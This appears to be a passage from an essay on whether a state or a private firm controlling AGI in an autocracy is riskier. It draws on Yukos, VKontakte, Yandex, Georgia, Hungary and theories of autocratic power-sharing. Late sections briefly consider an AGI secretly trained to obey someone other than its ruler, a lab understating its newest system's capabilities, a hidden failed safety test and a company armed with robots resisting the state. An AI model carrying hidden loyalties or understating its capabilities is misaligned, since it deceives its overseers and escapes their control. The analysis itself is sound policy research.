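An oligarch is a business owner whose wealth brings political power or depends on political favour. China's Communist Party governed for decades before the country had any large private fortunes, so no owner there has been in a position to dictate to it. In the former Soviet bloc, new governments and new fortunes emerged at the same time in the 1990s, and for several years it was unclear whether rulers or oligarchs would end up in control.

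### When firms capture the state

Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000), in *Seize the state, seize the day*, used the term "capture economy" for countries where some firms had shaped the rules to their own advantage, at considerable cost to society. In *State Capture in Transition*, a later statement to a South African inquiry, Hellman and Kaufmann distinguish state capture, where a firm pays officials to write the law in its favour, from administrative corruption, where a firm bribes an official to ignore a law.

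They use "state capture" to mean that firms capture the state, which is the reverse of its meaning in the state capture probability, k. Their measure is closer to the firm capture probability, j, although buying a favourable law is very different from directing a government's AI system.

A 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries measured state capture. Managers reported whether private payments to parliament, the executive, the courts, the central bank or political parties had directly and significantly affected their business. Each country's score was the share of firms affected. The survey also identified "captor firms", which had made such payments themselves.

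In high-capture countries, captor firms grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were over five times as likely to report that their property had become more secure. Firms overall grew less than half as fast in these countries as in low-capture ones. The survey can't show that capture caused all of this, because fast-growing firms can also afford larger bribes.

A low state capture score did not always mean good government. About a third of firms in Russia reported being affected by capture, but fewer than one in ten did in Hungary, then a young democracy, or in Belarus and Uzbekistan, which were already dictatorships. Owners may fail to capture the state because courts and voters stop them, or because the ruler is too strong to need their money. Hellman and Kaufmann found that countries with more civil liberties had much less capture on average, at any given pace of economic reform,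 though Belarus was an exception.

### How Russia's oligarchs gained and lost their leverage

In 1995 the Russian government was short of money and borrowed from a few private banks, offering shares in large state companies as security. It didn't repay the loans, and the banks then auctioned the shares, often to their own affiliates. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank acquired 78% of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million. The Moscow Times (2014) puts its later value at $40 billion.

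The following year President Boris Yeltsin faced an election he looked likely to lose. The new owners paid for much of his campaign, and their television channels supported him. After he won, the banker Vladimir Potanin became a deputy prime minister and the car dealer and media owner Boris Berezovsky joined the Security Council. These men had leverage because the president needed money and airtime to keep his job, even though they didn't command any police or soldiers.

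Vladimir Putin, who became president in 2000, didn't need the oligarchs in the same way. That June, prosecutors jailed Vladimir Gusinsky, whose channel NTV had criticised the government. He was out in three days and soon agreed to sell his media group to state-controlled Gazprom if the charges were dropped. In July Putin told a meeting of business leaders that "you have yourselves formed this very state", a remark Hellman and Kaufmann quote in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*. By most accounts, he offered to let them keep their companies if they stayed out of politics.

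### Yukos, from arrest to auction

Khodorkovsky kept funding opposition parties. Police arrested his business partner Platon Lebedev in July 2003 and Khodorkovsky, at gunpoint, that October. The attack on his company, Yukos, came afterwards, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* (2011) describes it almost day by day.

A local tax office had already inspected Yukos's accounts for 2000 and found only minor errors. In December 2003 the Tax Ministry inspected them again and concluded that Yukos had avoided tax by selling oil through 22 trading companies in low-tax regions, most of them shams with no staff or assets. On 15 April 2004 officials served Yukos with a demand for 99.4 billion roubles, about €2.9 billion, and gave it until the next day to pay.

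A Moscow court barred Yukos from selling some of its assets, which made it harder to raise money. The company's lawyers had four days to study at least 43,000 pages before the trial, and the court ruled against them on 26 May. Claims for the next three years followed, with double penalties for 2001 because Yukos was now a repeat offender. The claims for all four years came to about 580 billion roubles, or roughly $20 billion.

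The authorities then chose to sell Yuganskneftegaz, the subsidiary that produced most of Yukos's oil, before any less important asset. Dresdner Bank's investment arm had valued it at $15.7–18.3 billion, not counting tax claims still pending against it. At the auction on 19 December 2004, the only bidder, an obscure company called Baykalfinansgrup, bought 76.79% of the shares for $9.4 billion, between two-thirds and four-fifths of what the valuation implied. Yukos had persuaded an American judge to bar the expected buyer, a Gazprom subsidiary, which attended the auction but didn't bid.

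Within days, the state oil company Rosneft had bought Baykalfinansgrup. Rosneft also bought Yukos's debts to a group of foreign banks and took their place as a creditor in the bankruptcy case. A court declared Yukos insolvent in August 2006, and the company ceased to exist in November 2007. The government never passed a law nationalising it.

International judges disagreed about whether the tax claims were a pretext. The Strasbourg court found that Russia had denied Yukos a fair trial, applied some penalties retroactively and enforced the debt too fast. But according to its press release *European Court finds Russia did not misuse legal proceedings to destroy YUKOS* (2011), it also found that the tax evasion was real and that Yukos had not shown that other companies used the same scheme without being punished.

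A tribunal in The Hague went further in 2014. It found that Russia's main aim was to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and that Russian courts had "bent to the will" of the executive, as IISD's *Yukos v. Russia* reports. It awarded the majority shareholders $50 billion, after deducting 25% because they had abused the low-tax regions and a tax treaty with Cyprus.

The tribunal's account of the motive is more convincing, because collecting tax doesn't require selling a company's best asset first, and the asset went to the state. But both rulings support the finding that Yukos broke the rules, which made the method so effective. If most large owners have broken rules, a ruler can choose whom to prosecute and still produce genuine evidence in court.

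The owners gained little from winning abroad. The Strasbourg court awarded nearly €1.9 billion, but Russia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2017 that the government need not pay it. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal against the Hague award, which had grown with interest to more than $65 billion. The shareholders are unlikely to recover the full amount, according to *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025) from OSW, a Polish research institute. By then they had sold some vodka trademarks for €1.6 million and secured the seizure of a plot of land in London.

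### How Pavel Durov lost VKontakte

An oil field is easy to seize because it produces the same oil whoever owns it. A technology company depends more on its staff, so VKontakte and Yandex are closer comparisons for an AI lab.

Pavel Durov co-founded VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, in 2006. In December 2011 the security service, the FSB, asked him to close groups organising protests against a rigged parliamentary election, and he publicly refused. Two years later the FSB asked for the personal data of people running groups that supported the protests in Ukraine. Durov later said he refused this too.

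Pavel Durov had never held a majority of VKontakte, the social network he co-founded, so the state didn't need to seize his shares. In April 2013 his two co-founders sold their 48% to United Capital Partners, a Russian investment fund. The other large shareholder was Mail.ru, an internet group controlled by the metals billionaire Alisher Usmanov. In January 2014 Durov sold his own 12% to Ivan Tavrin, who ran Usmanov's mobile phone company, and Tavrin soon passed it to Mail.ru. VKontakte dismissed Durov as chief executive in April, and he left Russia. That September Mail.ru bought the fund's shares for $1.47 billion, which gave it full ownership of the network.

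Every step was a private sale, and nobody has proved that the Kremlin ordered any of them. It may not have needed to, because the other owners could see that the network was worth less with a defiant founder in it. Police had already searched VKontakte's offices in 2013 over a traffic incident that Durov denied being involved in. In 2021 Usmanov's group sold its controlling stake in the company, by then called VK, to Sogaz, an insurer with close ties to Gazprom and people near Putin. The new chief executive was the son of Putin's deputy chief of staff.

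### How the state gained a hold over Yandex

Yandex, Russia's leading search engine, gave the state influence in stages. In 2009 it issued a special share to Sberbank, the state-controlled savings bank, for one euro. The share let Sberbank veto the sale of more than 25% of Yandex to any single buyer, but gave it no say in running the business.

In 2019 a member of Russia's parliament proposed limiting foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20%. Yandex's parent company was Dutch and most of its shares traded in New York, so the bill could have broken it up. In November Yandex agreed to transfer the special share to a new Public Interest Foundation, whose board included universities and business associations as well as Yandex managers. The foundation could block any purchase of 10% or more, veto deals involving Russians' personal data or important technology, and temporarily replace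 the head of the Russian business in some circumstances. The sponsor withdrew the bill. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, kept his voting control, and the arrangement looked like a reasonable compromise at the time.

The state already had more influence over the news. A law in force from January 2017 made large news aggregators liable for false stories unless they came from registered media. Yandex responded by drawing its headlines only from outlets registered with the state regulator. An algorithm still chose the top stories, but its sources no longer included critical publications. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, tens of millions of people saw headlines on Yandex's home page that followed the official account. Yandex sold its news service to VK that September.

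By then the war had made the Dutch ownership untenable. On 4 February 2024 the parent company agreed to sell the Russian business for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion, in cash and its own shares. Yandex had been worth about $30 billion in late 2021. War and sanctions explain part of the fall, but Russia's rules for departing foreign owners also lowered the price. According to *Russian Countermeasures*, a memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in 2024 Russia expected these owners to accept a discount of at least 50% and pay a 15% exit tax. Russia later raised the exit tax to 35% and required presidential approval for any sale of assets worth over 50 billion roubles.

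The buyer was Consortium.First, an investment fund led by Yandex's Russian managers. The other participants were the oil company Lukoil and three little-known businessmen, according to Value The Markets' *Tech company Yandex is selling Russian operations for $5 billion*. Putin's spokesman welcomed the sale and said it mattered that the managers would be the main owners and that the company would keep operating. The deal closed in July 2024, giving the buyers more than 95% of Yandex's revenue, assets and staff. The rest, including a cloud business and about 1,300 people, continued abroad as Nebius.

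The Kremlin could have given Yandex to a state company, as it had done with Yukos's oil fields, but it apparently preferred to keep the people who knew how to run Yandex.

### Who directs Russian AI?

Sberbank is now at the centre of Russian AI. The state owns just over half of it through the National Wealth Fund. The bank led the drafting of the national AI strategy that Putin approved in 2019, and it develops the GigaChat models. Its chief executive since 2007, Herman Gref, is a former economy minister. Yandex, the other main developer, is private, but the Kremlin accepted its owners. At Sberbank's annual AI conference in November 2025, Putin ordered a national task force on generative AI.

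Gref may have considerable influence over what the government wants from AI, so j isn't zero. But he runs a state-controlled bank, and Putin could replace him. Neither Sberbank nor Yandex has built a model near the international frontier, partly because sanctions limit their access to chips. Russia's experience therefore shows how a ruler can gain control of a technology company, but not whether he could do so if the company had AGI.

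### An owner who took over a state

Bidzina Ivanishvili made his fortune in Russian banking and metals in the 1990s and then returned to his native Georgia. Forbes estimated his wealth in 2012 at $6.4 billion, more than a third of Georgia's annual economic output. The richest American technology owner's fortune equals only a few per cent of US output.

When the billionaire Bidzina Ivanishvili announced in October 2011 that he would enter Georgian politics, President Mikheil Saakashvili's government used several of the methods Putin had used. It revoked Ivanishvili's Georgian citizenship within days. It also tightened the rules on political donations, and in June 2012 a court fined him about $90 million for breaking them, although an appeals court halved the sum. When he didn't pay, officials seized assets from his bank.

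None of this stopped Ivanishvili. Most of his wealth had come from Russian assets that Saakashvili couldn't touch, and Ivanishvili sold many of them before the election. Saakashvili relied on the United States and the European Union, which insisted on a competitive vote. Parliament changed the constitution so that Ivanishvili, a French citizen, could stand. A video of guards abusing prisoners appeared two weeks before the vote and badly damaged the government. Ivanishvili's coalition, Georgian Dream, won 55% of the vote on 1 October 2012, and Saakashvili conceded.

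Ivanishvili was prime minister for only a year, but his party has governed ever since, often with his former employees in senior posts. His former head of security ran the interior ministry, which controls the police. Since December 2023 Ivanishvili's only formal title has been honorary chairman of the party. The United States sanctioned him a year later for undermining Georgian democracy, after a disputed election and the government's violent response to protests.

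Oligarchs can defeat rulers, as Ivanishvili did in Georgia in 2012, but their victory may leave no one to restrain them. Before then, Ivanishvili's money was a check on Saakashvili. Afterwards, Ivanishvili had both the money and control of the state. If he had owned an AGI, there would have been no meaningful difference between private and state control of it.

### Two changes of fortune in Hungary

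Lajos Simicska, a friend of Viktor Orbán since school, managed the finances of Orbán's party, Fidesz, and briefly ran the tax authority during Orbán's first government. After Fidesz returned to power in 2010, Simicska's construction company, Közgép, won a large share of public contracts, and his newspapers and television channel supported the government.

The two men fell out after the 2014 election, partly over a tax on advertising. On 6 February 2015, several of Simicska's senior editors resigned out of loyalty to Orbán, and Simicska publicly called the prime minister a vulgar name. His company Közgép then lost most of its public contracts, and the government moved state advertising to other owners' media, but it didn't jail him. Simicska hoped Fidesz would lose the 2018 election and let an opposition party use his billboards cheaply, but Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats. He closed his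 main newspaper within days and sold his companies that summer. His former television channel soon supported the government again.

Orbán had other owners to replace him with. The best known is Lőrinc Mészáros, a gas fitter from Orbán's home village who by 2025 was Hungary's richest man, with an estimated €3.5 billion. G4Media's *Ginerele și un prieten al premierului Viktor Orbán* (2025), a Romanian report based on Hungarian rich lists, counts nine people close to the government among the twenty richest. Their fortunes grew 232-fold between 2010 and 2025, compared with 7.5-fold for the other eleven. It is doubtful how much real control such owners had over their companies, since in November 2018 a group of them donated more than 400 media outlets to a single pro-government foundation.

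Orbán's defeat in April 2026 endangered these fortunes. Before the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, took office, the police froze the accounts of companies belonging to Gyula Balásy, who had designed Orbán's publicity campaigns. Reuters reported in May that Balásy had offered to give his companies to the state, saying he had done nothing illegal. Bloomberg reported in July that other associates of Orbán had moved money to the Middle East, Australia and Singapore.

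Parliament then created the National Asset Recovery and Protection Office. It can investigate crimes, sue to recover assets, take temporary control of companies and fine anyone who obstructs it up to 5 billion forints (about $16 million). Other European countries usually divide these powers between police, prosecutors and financial investigators. The Greek newspaper Kathimerini reported that under the bill the office could replace a company's managers and sign contracts over its assets without first going to court. Parliament added safeguards before the process ended, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary’s Parliament Adds Safeguards to Asset Recovery Office* (2026).

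By mid-November three former ministers were in custody in separate cases. One of them, Miklós Seszták, denies taking bribes over public contracts. Investigators found €17.6 million in cash, some of it buried in forests, but his lawyer denies that the money is his. Orbán calls the investigations political persecution. Arrests and frozen accounts aren't convictions, so it is too early to say how many of the fortunes made under Orbán will change hands.

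The new office may be the only practical way to undo sixteen years of favouritism. But a government that can replace a company's managers before a trial has a high k, and a later prime minister could use that power against an owner who had done nothing but oppose him. Hungary's courts will have to show that they can overrule the office.

The change of government also showed owners allied with other rulers that they could lose their fortunes if their ruler lost power, which gives them one more reason to help him keep it.

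### What decided these contests

| Contest | Who commanded police and prosecutors | Could the owner move the wealth? | Who could take over the business | Could the ruler lose an election? | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1996 | Yeltsin, but weakly | Partly | Nobody obvious | Yes | Owners gained influence |
| Yukos, 2003–07 | Putin | No | Rosneft | No | Ruler |
| VKontakte, 2013–14 | Putin | No, though the founder could leave | Usmanov's group | No | Owners acceptable to the ruler |
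| Yandex, 2019–24 | Putin | Less than 5% of the business | Its own managers | No | Ruler, through a sale |
| Georgia, 2011–12 | Saakashvili | Yes, mostly | Not needed | Yes | Owner |
| Hungary, 2015–18 | Orbán's appointees | No | Mészáros and others | Yes, but he won | Ruler |

Control of the police and prosecutors helped every ruler who won, but Saakashvili had it and still lost. The difference seems to be that he faced both an election he could lose and a rival whose money he couldn't reach. In Hungary, Simicska lost his companies eight years before Orbán lost office, which suggests that the chance of a ruler losing an election is little help to an owner who can't hold out until then.

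The table covers six prominent cases, and quiet bargains between rulers and owners rarely become public, so it can't show how much each condition matters on its own. It still gives some idea of what AGI might change.

Rival owners would matter less to a ruler who controlled AGI. Rosneft still needed Yukos's oil workers after taking over its main oil fields, and the Kremlin let Yandex's managers become owners because the company needed people to run it. A ruler who had seized a working AGI might use it to replace much of the staff, and the engineers would then lose the kind of bargaining power that protected Yandex's managers.

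A model's parameters are also easier to move than an oil field, but a founder who escapes with a copy may not settle the contest, because the ruler still has the original.

Elections could become less dangerous to whoever holds the AGI. Yeltsin needed the oligarchs' television channels, and Ivanishvili needed years of accumulated wealth to build an opposition. With AGI, a ruler could run surveillance and propaganda without asking any owner for help, and an owner could give a candidate far more help than money can buy, or withhold it.

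The largest change would be in who controls force. None of the owners in the six cases had soldiers of their own. *State Capture Analysis*, a guide for researchers, lists the "threat of violence" among the ways private actors can make a state serve their interests, but few large owners have been able to threaten a national government with violence.

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman who owned the Wagner Group, a private army fighting in Ukraine, came closest to prevailing over a ruler. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with the state, which would have ended his control of them. He seized a military headquarters in Rostov and sent a column to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow before accepting a deal. He died in a plane crash two months later. Putin said after the mutiny that the state had paid Wagner 86 billion roubles in the previous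 year, so Prigozhin depended on the government he was threatening for money as well as ammunition.

A company with a new AGI would be in a similar position at first. It would need electricity, chips and staff, all within reach of the police. A ruler who remembered Prigozhin would probably act before the company could do without these resources. If he waited too long, he might face a company armed with robots, as in Forethought's scenario.

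A company's ability to resist the state wouldn't necessarily make private control safer. In the invented figures used earlier for a single-party autocracy, private control was safer by only 0.03, because k was 0.9. If AGI let the company resist and k fell to 0.3, the advantage would rise to 0.21. But a company that can defeat the state's police can also seize power more easily. If that raised F from 0.20 to 0.45, the advantage would shrink to 0.035.

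## Does it matter whether one person, a party, a family or the army rules?

A ruler who takes an AGI from its owner may still have to answer to the people who keep him in power, such as a party committee, a group of generals or his own relatives. Their ability to restrain him affects S, the risk of disastrous abuse by the state. A state-held AGI could weaken that restraint, probably more in some autocracies than in others.

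### Four kinds of autocracy

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) sorts autocracies mainly by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. In a dominant-party regime, a ruling party controls them and can sometimes constrain its own leader. In a military regime, the officer in charge has to consult other officers. In a monarchy, a royal family has control, and in a personalist regime, one man does, whatever his title. Idi Amin was a general, but his rule in Uganda counts as personalist because he shut most of the army out of decisions. Some regimes are hybrids of these types.

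The data cover 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. A regime ends when a different group starts supplying the leaders and making policy, even if another autocracy follows. The Iranian revolution of 1979 therefore ended one regime and began another. The median regime lasted 14 years.

| Type | How long it lasts | How it ends | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
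| Dominant-party | Typically two decades or more | By force in over 60% of cases | Usually another autocracy before 1990; democracy about two times in three since |
| Military | Median of 8 years | More often by negotiation or election than by force | Democracy more often than not |
| Personalist | Median of 8 years | By force in over 80% of cases | Usually another autocracy; democracy about half the time since 1990 |
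| Monarchic | Typically two decades or more | Mostly by force | Democracy in one country out of eight (Nepal) |

A monarchy had about a 2% chance of falling in any given year and a military regime about 13%. If those rates stayed constant, a monarchy would have a two-in-three chance of lasting 20 years and a military regime about a one-in-16 chance.

Removing a dictator usually doesn't bring democracy. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. If the state held an AGI when the ruler fell, another autocrat would most likely inherit it.

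Personalist rulers have the most to fear from losing office. According to Geddes and colleagues, 69% of them faced exile, prison or death afterwards, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. This may be why personalist rulers rarely negotiate their departure, and it would give them a strong motive to use AGI to stay in power.

These figures don't show that a regime's type causes the way it ends. Weak institutions, for example, might produce both one-man rule and a violent collapse. The sample of fallen monarchies is also tiny. More importantly, every regime in the data depended on human soldiers and officials, so the survival rates are weak evidence about a regime that could replace those people with AGI.

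### Why autocrats share power

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), argues that every dictator has to control the population he excludes from power and share power with allies who might turn on him. The allies have been more dangerous. Of 303 dictators who lost office unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, and whose manner of removal is clear, insiders removed 205. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise.

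A dictator and his allies can't rely on a court to enforce their agreements, so the allies' only real protection is the threat to overthrow him. Where that threat is credible, Svolik calls the regime a contested autocracy. But the allies can't be sure a rebellion would succeed, so they may let a small power grab pass. A ruler who gets away with several can become an established autocrat, whom his allies can no longer threaten. Stalin became one through the purges of the 1930s.

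Committees and term limits help because they make a power grab easier to notice, but they can't stop one unless the leader's allies are strong enough to punish it. According to Svolik, China's rules of collective leadership worked under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao because two evenly matched coalitions backed those rules, whereas Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping were too powerful for any rules to constrain them.

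Selectorate theory, developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, explains how much a leader's allies can demand for their support. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the members whose support he needs. A leader with a small coalition can keep its support with private rewards, such as contracts and houses, instead of spending on the public. He can also give its members less if many others could replace them.

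In a made-up example, a party leader needs 500 supporters out of a selectorate of 100,000. A supporter who defects to a challenger has a 1 in 200 chance of a place in the new coalition, so he has good reason to stay loyal for modest pay. A king who needs 20 of his 60 adult relatives has to offer more, because a relative who defects has a 1 in 3 chance of a place in the new coalition.

Geddes and colleagues object that the size of a ruler's coalition isn't enough. A junta and a military strongman might have coalitions of the same size, but only the junta's members can constrain their leader. This is a good objection, and for AGI it means asking what the coalition's members could do to a ruler who stopped rewarding them.

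Rulers also have to worry about how able their subordinates are. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a ruler and his chief minister, or vizier. A competent minister is better at judging which plotters are likely to succeed, so he knows when he would gain from betraying the ruler. Weak rulers therefore tend to choose mediocre but loyal ministers. They can't rely on threats to keep a competent minister loyal, because a ruler can only punish a traitor if he survives the betrayal.

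The army poses a similar problem, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, because a force strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough to remove him. It can also let him fall by refusing to defend him. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped shooting at protesters, and within days Nicolae Ceaușescu was arrested and executed. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had himself seized power from inside the regime, kept his army small and badly equipped.

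The risk of a coup depends partly on foreign enemies. McMahon and Slantchev point out in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) that officers who overthrow a government must then face whatever enemy it was facing. A strong outside threat can therefore make an army more loyal.

### What a state-held AGI would change

An AGI that replaced informers, police and soldiers would shrink the ruler's winning coalition as well as make the population easier to control. If the party leader in the example needed 50 supporters instead of 500, a defector's chance of a place in the next coalition would fall to one in 2,000, so the leader could pay each supporter less. In the extreme case, he would need only the people who operate the AGI.

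In a dominant-party regime, the main loss would be the party's ability to remove its leader. Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and they needed the head of the KGB to join them. If an AGI had run the KGB and reported only to Khrushchev, he would probably have learned of the plot early. But a party could avoid this by requiring several members of its top committee to approve important instructions to the AGI. The party would then have more control over the population and still be able to restrain its leader.

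The party would have to set up that arrangement before the leader had exclusive control, and it might not have long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while committees would still work at human speed. It gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast. A leader could become impossible to remove between one monthly party committee meeting and the next.

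Officers in a military regime have influence because soldiers follow their orders. If AI systems took over much of the fighting, the officers who controlled those systems would gain power over other officers, and an air force computing unit might end up commanding the navy. A junta would have reason to agree to divide control between the services, but any service would gain a great deal by breaking the agreement first. AGI could also undo the effect that McMahon and Slantchev describe, since an officer who seized it might be able to defeat both the government and the foreign enemy.

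Military rulers might also become less willing to leave office. They can negotiate their way out partly because they still have an army to go back to. If AGI made most of the army unnecessary, whoever controlled the AGI would give up nearly everything by handing it to a civilian government.

A personalist ruler would probably gain the most from an obedient AGI. He has often driven out the people capable of running his government well, because they could also have replaced him. The AGI would give him competent planning, policing and administration without a minister who might want his job. It could also guard him, which would remove much of the risk of a palace coup. But he may have few people able to build or check such a system, so he might depend on a company or a foreign supplier, which would raise the firm capture probability, j.

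Royal families often divide ministries, security forces and state companies among brothers and cousins. These posts keep relatives loyal and give each some means of resisting the ruler. An AGI would be much harder to divide. A king who controlled it could take back the other posts, but if he had given it to a brother, the brother could decide the succession. A king could also train the system to obey his chosen heir, so that the heir would not have to bargain with his uncles.

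The simple model of state and private control leaves out these differences because it treats the state as a single actor. Suppose S is 0.40 in an autocracy where colleagues can restrain the ruler and 0.60 in one where nobody can, with F at 0.20, k at 0.9 and j at zero as before. State control is then riskier than private control by 0.02 in the first country and 0.04 in the second. Moving from collective to personal rule raises the risk under state control by 0.20. With these invented numbers, who commands the AGI within the regime affects the risk at least five times as much as whether the state or a firm nominally holds it.

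### China under Xi Jinping

China meets any formal test of a dominant-party regime, but Xi Jinping has weakened most of the restraints that Svolik described. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. In 2022 Xi took a third term as Party leader, filled the rest of the Politburo Standing Committee with allies and named no successor. Xi has also removed many senior officers. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, China's second-ranking general, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking.

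The purges may show that no general can resist Xi, which would make him an established autocrat. Or they may show that he doesn't trust commanders he promoted himself, in which case the guardianship dilemma still worries him. Either way, he would have reason to want to control AGI himself rather than leave it to the army or the Politburo.

The Party could still recover its collective restraint after Xi, who is 73, as it did after Mao. Less than a month after Mao died in September 1976, other leaders had the central guard unit arrest his widow, Jiang Qing, and her three closest allies. The arrests succeeded because the guards obeyed those leaders. An AI security system that Mao had trained to obey his widow might have arrested the other leaders instead.

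If Xi personally controlled an AGI, he could make permanent a concentration of power that might otherwise be temporary. If Party members controlled it jointly, the Party's rule might last just as long, but they could replace a leader whose decisions threatened them.

### A royal family in the AI business

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, and the ruler of the richest, Abu Dhabi, is its president. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs G42, the country's main AI company, and leads Abu Dhabi's council on AI policy. G42's owners include Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, and two American investors, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake. A separate government institute develops the Falcon open-weight models.

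The national security adviser, a senior member of the ruling family, already runs G42, so it makes little sense to ask whether the state could take the company from its owners. Private shareholders may affect how it does business, but they could hardly stop him from using its systems for national security. It is more useful to ask which member of the family would command an AGI.

The family recently changed how it shares power. In March 2023 President Mohamed bin Zayed made his son Khaled crown prince of Abu Dhabi, passing over his brothers. On the same day he made Tahnoun and another brother deputy rulers of Abu Dhabi and a third brother a vice-president of the federation. These titles look like compensation, though the family doesn't explain such decisions. If G42 built an AGI, Tahnoun would hold something more valuable than any of these titles, and the president would have good reason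 to take direct control of it.

The country also depends on outsiders in ways that a large autocracy doesn't. Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents and do much of the technical work, and the American government decides how many advanced chips G42 may buy. Emirati models have so far trailed the best American and Chinese ones. An AGI there would probably rely on foreign technology, so Washington might restrain its use more effectively than anyone in Abu Dhabi could.

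### Could an autocrat rely on AI?

All of this assumes that AI would work well for the ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that a ruler who uses surveillance AI must choose between two kinds of error. A system that looks for opponents needs a threshold for calling someone risky. If the threshold is low, the system flags many innocent people, who resent their punishment, and if it is high, the system misses real opponents.

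Their main reason is that active opponents are rare. Suppose a system is 99% accurate and scans a million people, of whom 100 are active opponents. It will flag 99 of them along with 9,999 other people, so only about 1% of those flagged are opponents. People also adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, and local officials manipulate the data to please their superiors.

China's pandemic health codes had some of these problems. A red code could confine someone to quarantine, sometimes by mistake and with no workable appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from protesting over frozen bank accounts. Protests against the Covid restrictions spread across the country that November, and on 7 December the government abandoned most of the controls. Public anger may have helped change an important policy even under Xi, although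 the economic cost of the controls was also rising.

Anastasopoulos and Lian are right in principle that better AI can't remove the choice between errors, but AGI could make the errors far less damaging. Today the authorities need people to examine each alert, while an AGI could investigate all 10,098. If a second check were also 99% accurate and made independent mistakes, about 98 real threats and 100 innocent people would remain flagged. Real checks would make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller, and the AGI still couldn't detect what people kept entirely to themselves.

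A ruler may also tolerate many false alarms if he doesn't fear the reaction. Iran's AI cameras failed to enforce the dress code for women or prevent the mass protests of January 2026. The regime survived by shooting protesters, possibly killing more than 30,000. It needed thousands of people willing to shoot, a need that armed AI systems would remove if they always obeyed.

A more basic objection is that an autocrat might be unable to discipline the AI itself. Veitch (*Algorithmic A-Legality*, 2025) argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to autonomous AI as democracies are, because legal sanctions have no effect on it. Dictators also rely heavily on fear, but an AI system has no family to threaten or career to lose. In Egorov and Sonin's terms, an extremely capable AGI that was not reliably obedient would be the most dangerous minister a ruler could appoint.

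A ruler punishes people because they have aims of their own. If developers learned to make AGI reliably obedient, he would have no need to frighten it, and Veitch's difficulty would disappear. Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee such obedience in a system as capable as a human, so the difficulty remains. But it may not make a ruler cautious, because subordinates in autocracies often hide bad news. The head of a state lab might conceal a failed safety test rather than report it to a leader who wanted the system at once.

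Even if the AGI reliably obeyed someone, that person might not be the ruler. A ruler who couldn't examine its training himself would have to trust the engineers who trained it, and one of them might have secretly made it loyal to someone else, as Forethought warns. The most capable engineers would be the best at hiding this, so the ruler would again have to choose between able and loyal subordinates when deciding who should build the AGI.

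## Do private firms in an autocracy restrain the ruler?

An autocrat who can't build AGI himself depends on people who can. If they work for private companies, he may have to bargain with those companies even though no court protects them. If there were several labs, each would have its own technical knowledge, money and interests. A lab that didn't want to hand over a model could dispute the scope of the order. It could also send an older version or understate what its newest system can do, and officials might struggle to tell. The ruler would also want the lab to keep working well, so he might settle for less than he asked for.

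### The loan data that Alibaba and Tencent held back

The dispute over consumer-loan data is China's best-known example of this kind of resistance. In March 2018 the central bank launched Baihang, a credit-scoring company meant to cover about 460 million people with no formal credit history. It made affiliates of Alibaba and Tencent shareholders and expected them to hand over their data smoothly, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba refuse to disclose user data to state-backed credit company* (2019). An employee said Baihang wanted names, ID and phone numbers, and borrowing and repayment records, according to a Financial Times report quoted by PYMNTS.

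More than 700 other institutions agreed to share information. In April 2019 the Alibaba and Tencent affiliates also promised to move forward on cooperation, according to Caixin Global's *New Credit Bureau Finds Good Data Is Hard to Come By* (2019). Five months later the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the project, reported that they were refusing to share data. Baihang replied that it was still discussing data sharing and joint products with them, according to China Banking News. The companies may therefore have kept their data without ever refusing outright, by agreeing in principle and continuing to talk.

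The central bank later ordered more than a dozen firms, including Tencent, to share user data with Baihang and a second credit bureau by early December. Some resisted that order too, according to Central Banking's *PBoC pushes big techs to hand over user data, report says*. Caixin Global's *Ant Group Likely to Sell Stake in China's First Personal Credit Reporting* (2024) reported that Baihang was bringing in a state-owned company as its largest shareholder, partly because its existing shareholders had given it too little support.

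Large firms could therefore frustrate a powerful state body for years over something valuable to them. But the central bank wanted the data to improve lending, which is much less urgent than national security. There is also no sign that Xi Jinping took a personal interest in 2019, whereas a lab with an AGI could expect him to.

### Business money and political opposition

Private firms might also restrain a ruler by supporting his opponents. The political scientists Ansell and Samuels argue that democracy often comes from conflict among the rich. They think newly rich groups fear the state more than they fear the poor, because an autocratic elite can take their income and property. These groups therefore demand a share of political power as protection. On this theory, rising income inequality can make democracy more likely, because it often means that a new group is getting rich without political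 power. An older theory held that inequality instead protects dictatorships, because the elite fears that poor voters would tax its wealth away.

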